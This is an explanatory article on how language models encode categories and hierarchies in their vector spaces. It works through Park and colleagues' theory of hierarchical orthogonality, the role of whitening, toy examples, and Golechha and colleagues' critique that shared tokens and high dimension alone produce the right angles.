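# How language models arrange categories and hierarchies of concepts in their vector spaces

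## Tokens, vectors and angles in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Inside the network, words and texts are represented as vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as points or arrows in a space with one dimension per number. In the models discussed here, each vector has a few thousand numbers. Researchers who study concept geometry ask whether the arrangement of these vectors matches the arrangement of the things that the words mean. For example, they ask whether the vectors for "dog", "sparrow" and "trout" fall into groups that correspond to mammal, bird and fish, and whether those groups nest as the concepts do, with dog inside mammal and mammal inside animal. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It has practical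 uses because someone who knows how a model stores a concept can try to detect it there or change it. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama family, whose internal numbers researchers can download and inspect.

### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes fragments. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Gemma has about 256,000. This splitting complicates the study of concepts through words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the model has no single vector for that word. Conversely, one token can belong to several words. For example, "est" is French for "east" but also begins "estuary"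 and "estrange". Researchers can avoid the first problem by using only words that are single tokens, but the second remains as noise.

Each token enters the network as a vector and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes the vector at each position, drawing on the text before it. The output of the last layer at the last position is the context vector, written λ(x) for a text x. It has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA-2 7B and 2,048 in Gemma 2B. The model also stores one fixed vector of the same length for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). To score a token as the next one, the model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products (the dot product). The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

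P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and four tokens: "king", "queen", and their French counterparts "roi" and "reine". Their unembedding vectors are (1, 1), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (7, 7) respectively, and the text "Long live the" has the context vector (−0.2, −0.2). The scores are −0.4, −1.6, −1.6 and −2.8, and the formula gives probabilities of 59 per cent for "king", 18 per cent each for "queen" and "roi", and 5 per cent for "reine".

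Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum at the bottom, so that

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The predictions depend only on the differences between unembedding vectors. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector does not change the predictions, so the zero point of the unembedding space is arbitrary.

### Concepts as directions

The difference γ(queen) − γ(king) is an arrow from "king" to "queen". If the arrow from "man" to "woman" points the same way, and so do the arrows for other such pairs, the shared direction is a candidate for how the model represents the concept of gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from this case to the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's vector space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the idea's appeal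 to word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern did not hold for all analogies. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

A language model may represent a concept linearly in at least three senses, which Park and colleagues distinguished in 2023. Word pairs that differ only in that concept may have parallel differences. A weighted sum of the context vector's coordinates may indicate the concept's value in the next word. Adding a fixed vector to the context vector may change that value without changing other concepts. In tests of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, the differences between paired words aligned for all but one concept, the relation of a thing to its part ("bus" and "seats"). Park and colleagues also added increasing amounts of a male-to-female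 vector to the context vector of "Long live the". "Queen" overtook "king" as the most probable next word, and at the largest amount "king" was no longer in the top five.

That is good evidence for particular concepts in one model, but it does not extend to every concept. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features of the input are directions, has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

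The hypothesis has two gaps when applied to categories and hierarchies. First, gender can be studied through word pairs such as king and queen, but "is an animal" has no such pairs, because no word matches "dog" in every respect except being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) identify this limit of the earlier method in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Second, the definition determines a concept vector's direction but not its length. If adding a vector v makes a female word more likely and changes nothing else, adding 2v does the same more strongly. This doesn't matter for steering a model, but a statement like "mammal equals animal plus something" requires definite lengths, because the result of adding or subtracting two vectors depends on them. A theory of hierarchy therefore needs a vector with both a direction and a length for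 each individual attribute.

### Which angles count

The softmax formula creates a further difficulty for claims about right angles. Angles depend on an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The cosine of the angle between u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and a vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. The dot product is the most familiar inner product, but uᵀMv also defines one for any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

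The predictions of a language model do not single out one of these rules. Choose any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace

γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. In the new score, A⁻¹ meets A and the two cancel, which leaves the old score plus a term that is equal for all tokens and drops out of the softmax. Every probability for every text stays as it was. In the toy model, halve the second coordinate of each unembedding vector and double that of the context vector. The predictions are identical, yet the angle between "queen minus king" and "roi minus king" shrinks from 37 degrees to 31. Since training rewards a model only for its probabilities, Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect the ordinary dot product to carry meaning.

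Applying an invertible matrix to the vectors keeps parallel lines parallel, so the claim that "queen minus king" is parallel to "woman minus man" still holds afterward, but a claim that two concepts are at right angles may not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general rule. If rewriting a model changes some quantity but leaves the model's function intact, that quantity is a property of how the model is written down. By this standard, a cosine between raw unembedding vectors is not a definite property of the model, and a paper that reports angles should justify its choice of inner product.

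Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choices English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product makes the vectors of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal (at right angles).

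To find such a product they add an assumption about the vocabulary: learning that a randomly drawn word is French says next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Suppose a causal inner product uᵀMv exists, and suppose there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. With the concepts' vectors, scaled to unit length, as the columns of a matrix G, they prove that

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D,

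where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, the table of how much each coordinate varies and how far the coordinates vary together. D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and nothing in the argument says which entries. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, for convenience and without a principle behind it, and so arrive at M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. The same angles result from changing coordinates first and then using the ordinary dot product:

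g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here E[γ] is the mean unembedding vector, and Cov(γ)^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is the inverse of the covariance matrix. This transformation, called whitening, gives the vectors mean zero and equal variance in every direction, so their coordinates are uncorrelated.

In the toy model, the mean is (4, 4). The covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its inverse square root has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The context vector becomes (−0.6, −0.6).

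| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Whitened vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | −0.4 | (−1, −1) | 1.2 | 59% |
| queen | (5, 3) | −1.6 | (1, −1) | 0 | 18% |
| roi | (3, 5) | −1.6 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 18% |
| reine | (7, 7) | −2.8 | (1, 1) | −1.2 | 5% |

Whitening turns a narrow parallelogram into a square. "Queen minus king" is now (2, 0) and "roi minus king" is (0, 2), so the angle between gender and language increases from 37 to 90 degrees, while the probabilities stay the same.

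Whitening also removes the ambiguity described above. Applying a matrix A to the unembedding vectors beforehand also changes their covariance matrix, so the whitened angles stay the same. The angles do depend on the vocabulary. Deleting "reine" from the toy model and whitening the remaining three vectors makes the angle between the same two differences 60 degrees, because the vocabulary no longer contains a feminine French word. The formula's only information about meaning comes from the spread of the token vectors.

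In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal after whitening, and most of the exceptions made sense, such as the pairs of languages. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in that model. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, but the whitened version still worked. This supports whitening in Gemma 2B, which most studies of hierarchy use. It is less clear how much the near-right angles prove, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

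The construction applies only to the last layer, where the softmax ties context vectors to unembedding vectors, and Lee and colleagues warn against using it to justify claims about earlier layers. Largely the same group has since come to doubt that one flat geometry is enough. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two context vectors should count as close when they lead to similar predictions. They compare two paths from one text to another. The first is the straight line between the context vectors, and the second is the straight line between the average unembedding vectors predicted from the two texts. Halfway along the first path, continuations that suit both texts gain probability, while halfway along the second, the prediction is a plain mixture of the predictions for the two texts. In a model that matches captions to images, the midpoint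 of the first path between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours a picture of a black-and-white dog.

### WordNet and the organism tree

To test whether a model's vectors reflect a hierarchy, researchers need a hierarchy that does not come from the model. Nearly all take it from WordNet, a hand-made database of English. WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links noun synsets by the relation "is a kind of". For example, an owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. In each link, the more general concept is called the parent and the more specific one is called the child.

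In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues attach to each synset all the words found in it or anywhere below it, together with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. "Dog" therefore counts as a word for both mammal and animal. They keep the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which leaves 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. A child's tokens are always among its parent's, which follows from the meaning of "is a kind of". The estimates for parent and child therefore share data, and a good part of the later dispute is about this overlap.

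A WordNet noun can have several parents, so Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assign each noun a single parent and drop words with more than one sense among their candidates. Their running example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" is at the top, with children "plant" and "animal". The children of "plant" are "flower" and "tree", and the children of "animal" are "bird" and "fish". "Bird" is two links from "fish" and four from "flower". If a model's geometry follows the hierarchy, the six arrows from parent to child should reflect it in some way.

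According to Park and colleagues, the vector for a child concept is its parent's vector plus a second vector at right angles to the parent's. They also hold that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four). Critics object that whitening and high dimension produce the same right angles and simplices even for meaningless categories. Nava and Wyart accept the pattern as real and derive it from how often words occur near one another in text, without assuming that the model has a mechanism specifically for hierarchy.

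## The claim that hierarchy appears as right angles

Park and colleagues presented their theory of hierarchy at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The theory derives the right angles from what a concept vector should do to a model's predictions. Suppose that only four words can follow the text "I have a": "car" with probability 60 per cent, "flower" with 20, "dog" with 16 and "tiger" with 4. (The text and words come from their conference talk, but the percentages are only for illustration.) Someone who adds an "is an animal" vector to the context vector wants animals to become more probable and nothing else to change. If the vector quadruples the odds of each animal against each non-animal word, the new probabilities are 37.5 per cent for "car", 12.5 for "flower", 40 for "dog" and 10 for "tiger". The total probability of animals rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but "dog" is still four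 times as probable as "tiger", and "car" is still three times as probable as "flower".

A vector for "animal" should not change the odds of "dog" against "tiger". If it did, it would represent more than being an animal, perhaps being a pet. It should also not favour mammals over birds, since both are animals. The functional argument for hierarchical orthogonality is that if the animal vector has no effect on the choice between mammal and bird, it should be at right angles to whatever vector controls that choice.

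### Which concepts must stay the same

Park and colleagues treat an attribute such as "animal" as a set of tokens, written Y(animal). They build two kinds of concept from attributes. A feature is the presence or absence of one attribute, such as "animal or not", and a contrast is a choice between two attributes, such as "mammal or bird".

Under Definition 2 of the paper, an attribute z is subordinate to an attribute w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w), so mammal is subordinate to animal. A whole concept is subordinate to another if all its values fall inside a single value of the other. For example, "mammal or bird" is subordinate to "animal or not" because mammals and birds are both animals, and "car or flower" is subordinate to it because cars and flowers are both non-animals. "Dog or sparrow" is not subordinate to "mammal or bird", because a dog is a mammal and a sparrow is a bird.

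This definition refers only to sets, so {dog, sandwich, running} is a child of {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}, an example Park and colleagues give. The hierarchy reflects meaning only if someone chooses the sets to reflect it, which is why they rely on WordNet.

Definition 3 then makes the demand on a concept vector exact. Let ℓ be a context vector, in the coordinates where the ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product. A vector v linearly represents a feature or contrast W if, for every ℓ and every α > 0,

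P(W = 1 | ℓ + αv) > P(W = 1 | ℓ), and

P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ) for every concept Z that is subordinate to W or causally separable from it.

For a feature, W = 1 means that the next token has the attribute, and for a contrast, it means that the token has the second of the two values. The second condition concerns relative probabilities. In the example above, the probability of "dog" rose from 16 to 40 per cent, but its odds against "tiger" did not change. The group's 2023 definition imposed this condition only for causally separable concepts. The new definition also imposes it for subordinate concepts, and all the results about hierarchy depend on this addition.

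### How a direction acquires a length

The condition on subordinate concepts is stricter than it looks, because a contrast between two single tokens also counts as a concept. Let u be a vector of length 1 that satisfies Definition 3 for "animal or not". Adding αu to the context vector changes the log odds of a token y₁ against a token y₀ by

α u·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)),

where g(y) is the whitened unembedding vector from the previous section. The contrast between "dog" and "sparrow" is subordinate to "animal or not", so its odds must stay the same, and that requires u·g(dog) = u·g(sparrow). The same reasoning applies to any two animal tokens. It also applies to any two tokens outside the category, such as "car" and "flower". Between "car" and "dog" the odds have to shift towards "dog", so u·g(dog) must be larger than u·g(car).

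Over the whole vocabulary, the inner product with u therefore has only two values, a higher one for animal tokens and a lower one for all others. Call the gap between them b. Since the zero point of the unembedding space is arbitrary, it can sit wherever the lower value becomes zero. The result is Theorem 4:

u·g(y) = b for every token y in Y(animal), and u·g(y) = 0 for every other token.

The animal tokens all lie on one flat sheet (a hyperplane), and the rest of the vocabulary lies on a parallel sheet through the origin, a distance b from the first. "Cat" is therefore exactly as much an animal as "dog", and no token can be only partly an animal.

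The distance b supplies the length that the linear representation hypothesis left open. Park and colleagues define the concept vector as v(animal) = b·u, the arrow that runs straight from the origin to the animal sheet. Each animal token's vector is then v(animal) plus a remainder at right angles to it. The inner product of v(animal) with an animal token is b², which is also the squared length of v(animal), so the ratio

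v(animal)·g(y) / ‖v(animal)‖²

should be 1 for animal tokens and 0 for all others. This is a prediction that one can check on a real model. If several directions satisfy Definition 3, Park and colleagues take the one with the largest b.

Once the vectors have lengths as well as directions, subtracting them has a definite meaning. The difference v(bird) − v(mammal) has the same positive inner product with every bird token, the same negative inner product with every mammal token, and an inner product of zero with every other token. Adding it to a context vector moves probability from mammals to birds without favouring "sparrow" over "owl". Park and colleagues prove that such differences satisfy Definition 3 for contrasts. This extends the older "queen minus king" construction to categories that have no matched word pairs.

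One practical difficulty with Theorem 4 is choosing the origin. Each concept gives one equation that the origin must satisfy. In a space with d dimensions, d concepts with linearly independent directions determine the origin uniquely, and it may not satisfy the equations for further concepts. In their experiments, Park and colleagues use the average unembedding vector as the origin. This is a reasonable substitute for narrow concepts. If 1 per cent of the vocabulary are animal tokens, for example, the average lies only 1 per cent of the way from the lower sheet to the upper one.

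The other, more serious difficulty is that Gemma 2B has about 125 times as many tokens as coordinates, and each token adds an equation that the direction must satisfy. An exact solution would require a very unusual arrangement of the tokens, which Park and colleagues accept that training is unlikely to produce. They expect the animal tokens' inner products with the direction to scatter around the upper value and those of other tokens around zero, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between the two values. The theorems describe the exact case, so how far they carry over to an approximate one has to be tested empirically.

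### From equal inner products to a right angle

Hierarchical orthogonality is the claim that v(animal) is at right angles to the increment v(mammal) − v(animal). The derivation begins with what the increment does to each kind of token. By Theorem 4, its inner product with g(y) is

- b(mammal)² − b(animal)² if y is a mammal,
- −b(animal)² if y is an animal but not a mammal,
- 0 if y is not an animal.

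The first value exceeds the second by b(mammal)². (The printed proof has b instead of b² here, which does not affect the argument.) Adding the increment to a context vector therefore raises the odds of mammals against other animals, but does not change the odds between two mammals or between two non-mammal animals. By Definition 3, the increment is a linear representation of the contrast "other animal or mammal".

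Both sides of this contrast consist of animals, so the contrast is subordinate to "animal or not", and adding v(animal) must leave it unchanged. In terms of tokens, this means v(animal)·(g(dog) − g(sparrow)) = 0, which Theorem 4 already established.

One step remains. The zero just obtained is the inner product of v(animal) with a difference between two token vectors, and hierarchical orthogonality needs it for a difference between two concept vectors. Park and colleagues close this gap with the causal inner product. Under it, the vector that changes a concept when added to the context is also the vector that separates the concept's words in the vocabulary. If v(animal) has no effect on the choice between mammals and other animals, it must be at right angles to the vector that controls the choice, which is the increment. Hence

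v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

The importance of this last step is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose every non-animal token is at (0, 0), all mammals are at one point and all birds are at another, and both of those points have first coordinate 1. Then v(animal) is (1, 0), and Theorem 4 holds exactly for animal, mammal and bird in each of the following cases.

| Mammal tokens | Bird tokens | v(mammal) | Increment | Angle with v(animal) |
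|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 72° |
| (1, 1.41) | (1, −0.71) | (1, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 90° |

In the second row, adding v(animal) raises mammals and birds equally and adding v(mammal) raises only mammals, as Definition 3 requires, but there is no right angle. The third row is the second row with each vector's second coordinate divided by √2. If the context vectors change to compensate, the two rows give the same predictions.

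The animal tokens all lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1. The increment is at right angles to v(animal) exactly when v(mammal) is also on that line. In the second row v(mammal) is off the line, and the change of scale in the third row moves it back. Perfect control over the output therefore guarantees the right angle only in coordinates where concept vectors and token vectors match up.

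This dependence on the inner product is general. Yao and colleagues compare steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations, with probes, whose weights read a property from the activations. The two transform differently under a change of coordinates, as do the context and unembedding vectors in the softmax formula, though researchers often treat them alike. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the trivial one, which always returns zero. An inner product provides a nontrivial rule, but it is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve lengths and angles. The proof of hierarchical orthogonality needs such a conversion, so the choice of inner product is a premise of the theorem.

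The proof also extends the causal inner product beyond its original scope. Park and colleagues introduced it for concepts that vary independently of each other. Nested concepts do not, because a word cannot name a mammal without naming an animal. The proof still applies the rule that concepts that don't interfere with each other are at right angles, here to "animal or not" and "other animal or mammal". This extension is natural, but it adds a requirement on the inner product that whitening does not obviously satisfy for every nested pair.

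The angle between the increment and v(animal) also depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the first row of the table, doubling v(mammal) to (2, 2) would keep its direction but change the increment to (1, 2), reducing the angle from 90 to 63 degrees.

### The four parts of Theorem 8

Theorem 8 collects four right angles of this kind. The examples use the organism tree, with mammal as a further child of animal.

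| Part | What is at right angles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | a parent and the increment to its child | v(animal) and v(mammal) − v(animal) |
| (b) | a parent and the contrast between two of its children | v(animal) and v(bird) − v(mammal) |
| (c) | a contrast and another contrast nested under one of its sides | v(animal) − v(plant) and v(bird) − v(mammal) |
| (d) | successive increments down a chain | v(animal) − v(organism) and v(mammal) − v(animal) |

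Part (b) is the original intuition that making a text more "animal" should not favour birds over mammals. It follows from (a) because the increments from animal to bird and from animal to mammal are both at right angles to v(animal), so their difference, v(bird) − v(mammal), is too.

In part (c), replacing a plant with an animal should not affect which animal it is. By (b), v(animal) is at right angles to v(bird) − v(mammal). Neither mammals nor birds are plants, so "mammal or bird" is also subordinate to "plant or not", and v(plant) is at right angles to the same difference. Subtracting shows that v(animal) − v(plant) is at right angles to v(bird) − v(mammal), which is (c).

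Part (d) says that each level of the tree adds something in a new direction. Here (a) applies three times, to organism and animal, to animal and mammal, and to organism and mammal. In each case the right angle and Pythagoras' theorem give the squared length of the difference, for example

‖v(mammal) − v(animal)‖² = ‖v(mammal)‖² − ‖v(animal)‖².

The squared lengths of the two successive increments add up to ‖v(mammal)‖² − ‖v(organism)‖², because the terms in v(animal) cancel. This sum is also the squared length of the direct arrow from organism to mammal. The three arrows therefore form a triangle that satisfies Pythagoras' theorem, so the two increments are perpendicular.

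The vector for a concept deep in the tree is therefore the vector at the top plus a series of increments, all at right angles to one another. Their squared lengths add, so more specific concepts have longer vectors. The cosine of the angle between a parent and its child is the parent's length divided by the child's, so the two are not themselves at right angles, though the claim is often misread that way. If the top vector and every increment had length 1, the angle between parent and child would be 45 degrees at the first step, 35 at the second and 30 at the third.

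Under the exact theory, siblings need not have similar vectors. Park and colleagues argue that v(mammal) and v(bird) should have a substantial cosine because both contain v(animal), and they report that the similarities between concept vectors in Gemma 2B follow the WordNet tree. But in the first row of the earlier table, v(mammal) is (1, 1) and v(bird) is (1, −1). Their increments point in opposite directions and cancel the contribution of v(animal) to the cosine, so the two vectors are at right angles.

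The problem also arises outside the toy case. Birds and plants are both non-mammals, so the contrast "bird or plant" is subordinate to "mammal or not". By the rule that proves part (c), v(mammal) is at right angles to v(plant) − v(bird), so it has the same inner product with v(bird) and v(plant). An exact version of the theory would thus make mammals no closer to birds than to plants. If sibling categories in a real model are closer to each other than to more distant categories, as Park and colleagues find, the likely reason is that bird tokens have a somewhat positive inner product with the mammal vector, where Theorem 4 requires zero. Adding the mammal vector would then also make bird tokens more probable relative to car tokens. The parent and the increment can still be at right angles, because that does not depend on the angle between siblings.

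### What is assumed and what has to be measured

Theorem 8 proves that the four right angles follow if every concept involved has a perfect vector representation and the inner product is causal in the required sense. Park and colleagues do not try to show that training produces such representations, and say that they only describe the structure that linear representations have if they exist. Whether a given model has these vectors, how good the whitened inner product is, and how large the actual angles are all have to be measured. To test whether the vectors exist in Gemma 2B, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70 per cent of a concept's words. The remaining words mostly had ratios near 1, as Theorem 4 predicts, while random words had ratios near 0.

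They also tested Definition 3 directly by adding a vector of length 1 for the contrast "plant or animal" to the context vectors of Gemma 2B. The log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06. Both changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 over word pairs. Two other pairs of contrasts gave similar results. With "fluid or solid" as the parent contrast, its log odds rose by 9.8, and those of the nested contrast "crystal or food" rose by 0.4.

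The averages agree well with the theory. The spread is harder to reconcile with it, because Definition 3 requires that no individual pair change, and a shift of 1.2 in log odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.3. After whitening, a random vector of length 1 would shift the log odds of random token pairs with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The parent vector therefore does not systematically favour reptiles or mammals, but it shifts the odds between individual words nearly as much as an unrelated vector would. The text does not affect these results, because the change in log odds depends only on the added vector and the two tokens.

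The theory also assumes that a concept is a set of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes most named entities. Babe Ruth is a baseball player, but his name takes more than one token, so he belongs to no set Y(w). The result, like whitening, applies only to the last layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

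Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects to starting from sets of words, arguing that a concept also consists of the attributes its members share. Xiong instead proposes that each attribute corresponds to a direction with a threshold, and that a concept is the region of space where all its attributes pass their thresholds. A more specific concept has more attributes, so it occupies a smaller region inside its parent's. Eagles, for example, have feathers and lay eggs like other birds, and can also hunt. This nesting does not require right angles. WordNet does not list the attributes this approach requires, so Xiong had GPT-4o generate them. The test results therefore depend partly on the attributes GPT-4o produced.

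Even accurate measurements of right angles would not explain why they occur, since no term in the training objective requires a vector that changes only "animal". Nava and Wyart therefore object to deriving the geometry from what a concept vector ought to do, and argue that it "need not arise from exact orthogonal concept directions".

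## The objection that right angles come from whitening and high dimension

Nava and Wyart accept that the right angles reflect how people use words, but Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues do not. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they argue that whitening a space of 2,048 dimensions makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, so a meaningless category fits the theory as well as "mammal" does. The critique began in 2024 as an online post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. A longer version at ICLR 2025 added a theoretical argument and called the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". If their argument holds, a right angle between v(animal) and the increment to v(mammal) is not evidence that a model has learned that mammals are animals.

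### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper can form any angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost always close to perpendicular. To see why, let u and v be vectors of length 1 with independent random directions in n dimensions. Their cosine is u·v. Rotating the whole space does not change it, so v may as well point along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of u. This coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the n coordinates of u add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. Hence

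E[u·v] = 0 and E[(u·v)²] = 1/n,

and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n. This is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred and 0.022 in Gemma 2B's 2,048. A cosine of 0.022 means an angle about 1.3 degrees away from 90. In Gemma's space, fewer than one random pair in 100,000 would have a cosine beyond 0.1 in either direction. Golechha and colleagues add that the number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a vocabulary can be far larger than the dimension and still consist of nearly orthogonal vectors.

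This does not yet explain hierarchical orthogonality. Suppose v(animal) and v(mammal) were two random vectors of length 1. Their inner product would be about 0, and so

v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) ≈ 0 − 1 = −1.

If all concept vectors were nearly orthogonal to one another, the increment would have a length of about √2 and form an angle of 135 degrees with the parent vector (a cosine of −0.71), so the central claim of the theory would fail badly. The objection requires the token vectors to be nearly orthogonal and the parent and child to share some of them. Its short version, that almost everything is almost orthogonal, leaves this out.

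### How whitening spreads the tokens out

The token vectors of a trained model are not random, and before whitening many of them may point in similar directions. Whitening shrinks the directions where the vectors vary a lot and stretches those where they vary little, which pushes the tokens apart. Golechha and colleagues start with a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal, but Golechha and colleagues expect most pairs to be nearly orthogonal.

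A short calculation shows how close. Let X be the table with one row for each of the k tokens, containing its unembedding vector minus the mean. After whitening, the inner products between all pairs of tokens form the Gram matrix

k X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = kP,

where P is a projection onto an n-dimensional subspace. Any such projection has n as the sum of its diagonal entries and also as the sum of the squares of all its entries. The squared lengths of the whitened tokens therefore average n, and the squares of all the inner products add up to k²n. If every token has the same length, the squared cosine between two different tokens averages

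(k − n) / (n(k − 1)).

With 2,048 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, the square root of this is 0.022, the same as for random vectors. The result does not depend on what the model has learned. It also approaches zero as the number of tokens falls towards the number of dimensions, as in the simpler case.

However, this is an average over about 33 billion pairs of tokens. A category of 300 words contributes only about 45,000 of them, so "dog" and "cat" can remain much closer to each other than to "carburettor" without visibly changing the average. Whitening determines how similar a typical pair of tokens is, but it doesn't erase the similarities between related words.

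Park and colleagues compared the two inner products in Gemma 2B. When they subtracted the mean but did not whiten, the cosines between parents and increments were no longer close to zero. This result cannot settle the dispute, because both groups would expect it. Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening produces the right angles, while Park and colleagues' theory predicts right angles only under the causal inner product.

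### Bleggs, rubes and lants

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the role of shared tokens with a made-up hierarchy. The vocabulary has six tokens, the letters a to f, in a six-dimensional space. Whitening makes the token vectors orthogonal, and for simplicity each has length 1. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". These categories are unrelated to how anyone uses the letters.

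The post writes the vector for "blegg" as a + b + c and the vector for "lant" as a, and states that parts (a), (b) and (c) of Theorem 8 then hold. Part (a) does not. The inner product of a + b + c with a is 1, and its inner product with itself is 3, so

(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The angle between parent and increment is about 145 degrees because the blegg vector has the wrong length. Under Theorem 4, a concept vector must have the same inner product with each of its tokens as with itself. For a + b + c, these inner products are 1 and 3. For (a + b + c)/3, both are 1/3, so this vector has the correct length, and the parent and increment are at right angles.

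| Part of Theorem 8 | Inner product | With a + b + c | With (a + b + c)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | blegg · (lant − blegg) | −2 | 0 |
| (b) | blegg · (lant − nant) | 0 | 0 |
| (c) | (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) | 0 | 0 |

The rube vector has the matching form in each column. Part (d) needs a chain of three concepts, so suppose that {a, b, c, d} is a wider category that contains the bleggs. Its vector is (a + b + c + d)/4, and the increment from it to "blegg" is at right angles to the increment from "blegg" to "lant". Meaningless categories therefore satisfy the whole theorem once the length is right.

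Suppose all tokens are orthogonal and have length 1, and a parent category has N of them. The parent's vector is the average of its tokens, so its inner product with itself and with each of those tokens is 1/N. A child's vector is the average of some of those tokens, so its inner product with the parent's vector is also 1/N. The parent's vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's, whichever tokens belong to the child. Whitening as Park and colleagues define it also subtracts the mean, which would give the six letters cosines of −0.2 with each other instead of 0. The inner product of the parent's vector with that difference would still be zero, because subtracting the mean lowers every inner product by the same amount.

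Park and colleagues give a version of this argument in an appendix. They treat the shuffled tokens as independent random vectors and use the average of a category's tokens as its concept vector, which is close to the estimate they use in practice. The two terms again cancel, but with high probability instead of exactly. If the random vectors come from a normal distribution, the parent's average and the increment are statistically independent. Their cosine then behaves like that of any two random vectors, with a spread of 0.022 in Gemma's space. Both sides therefore agree that shared tokens can produce the right angle regardless of what the tokens mean.

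The letter example is consistent with Theorem 8, which applies whenever perfect concept vectors exist. With six tokens in six dimensions, every set of tokens has such a vector, because a suitable change to the context vector can make the bleggs more probable without altering the odds between any two bleggs or any two rubes. Because the theorem holds even for an arbitrary category like bleggs, its right angles cannot distinguish bleggs from mammals. Gemma 2B has too many tokens for most arbitrary sets to have a perfect vector, but near-orthogonal token vectors and a shared word list are enough to produce approximate right angles.

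Golechha and colleagues conclude that a measured result improves on the baseline only if it is clearly smaller than 1/√n. This threshold makes sense when researchers measure only the angle, but they can also remove the cause of the default right angle. The derivation depends on the parent and child estimates sharing tokens. If researchers estimate the two from different words, random tokens no longer produce a right angle, so any right angle that remains in a trained model needs another explanation.

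### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained matrix

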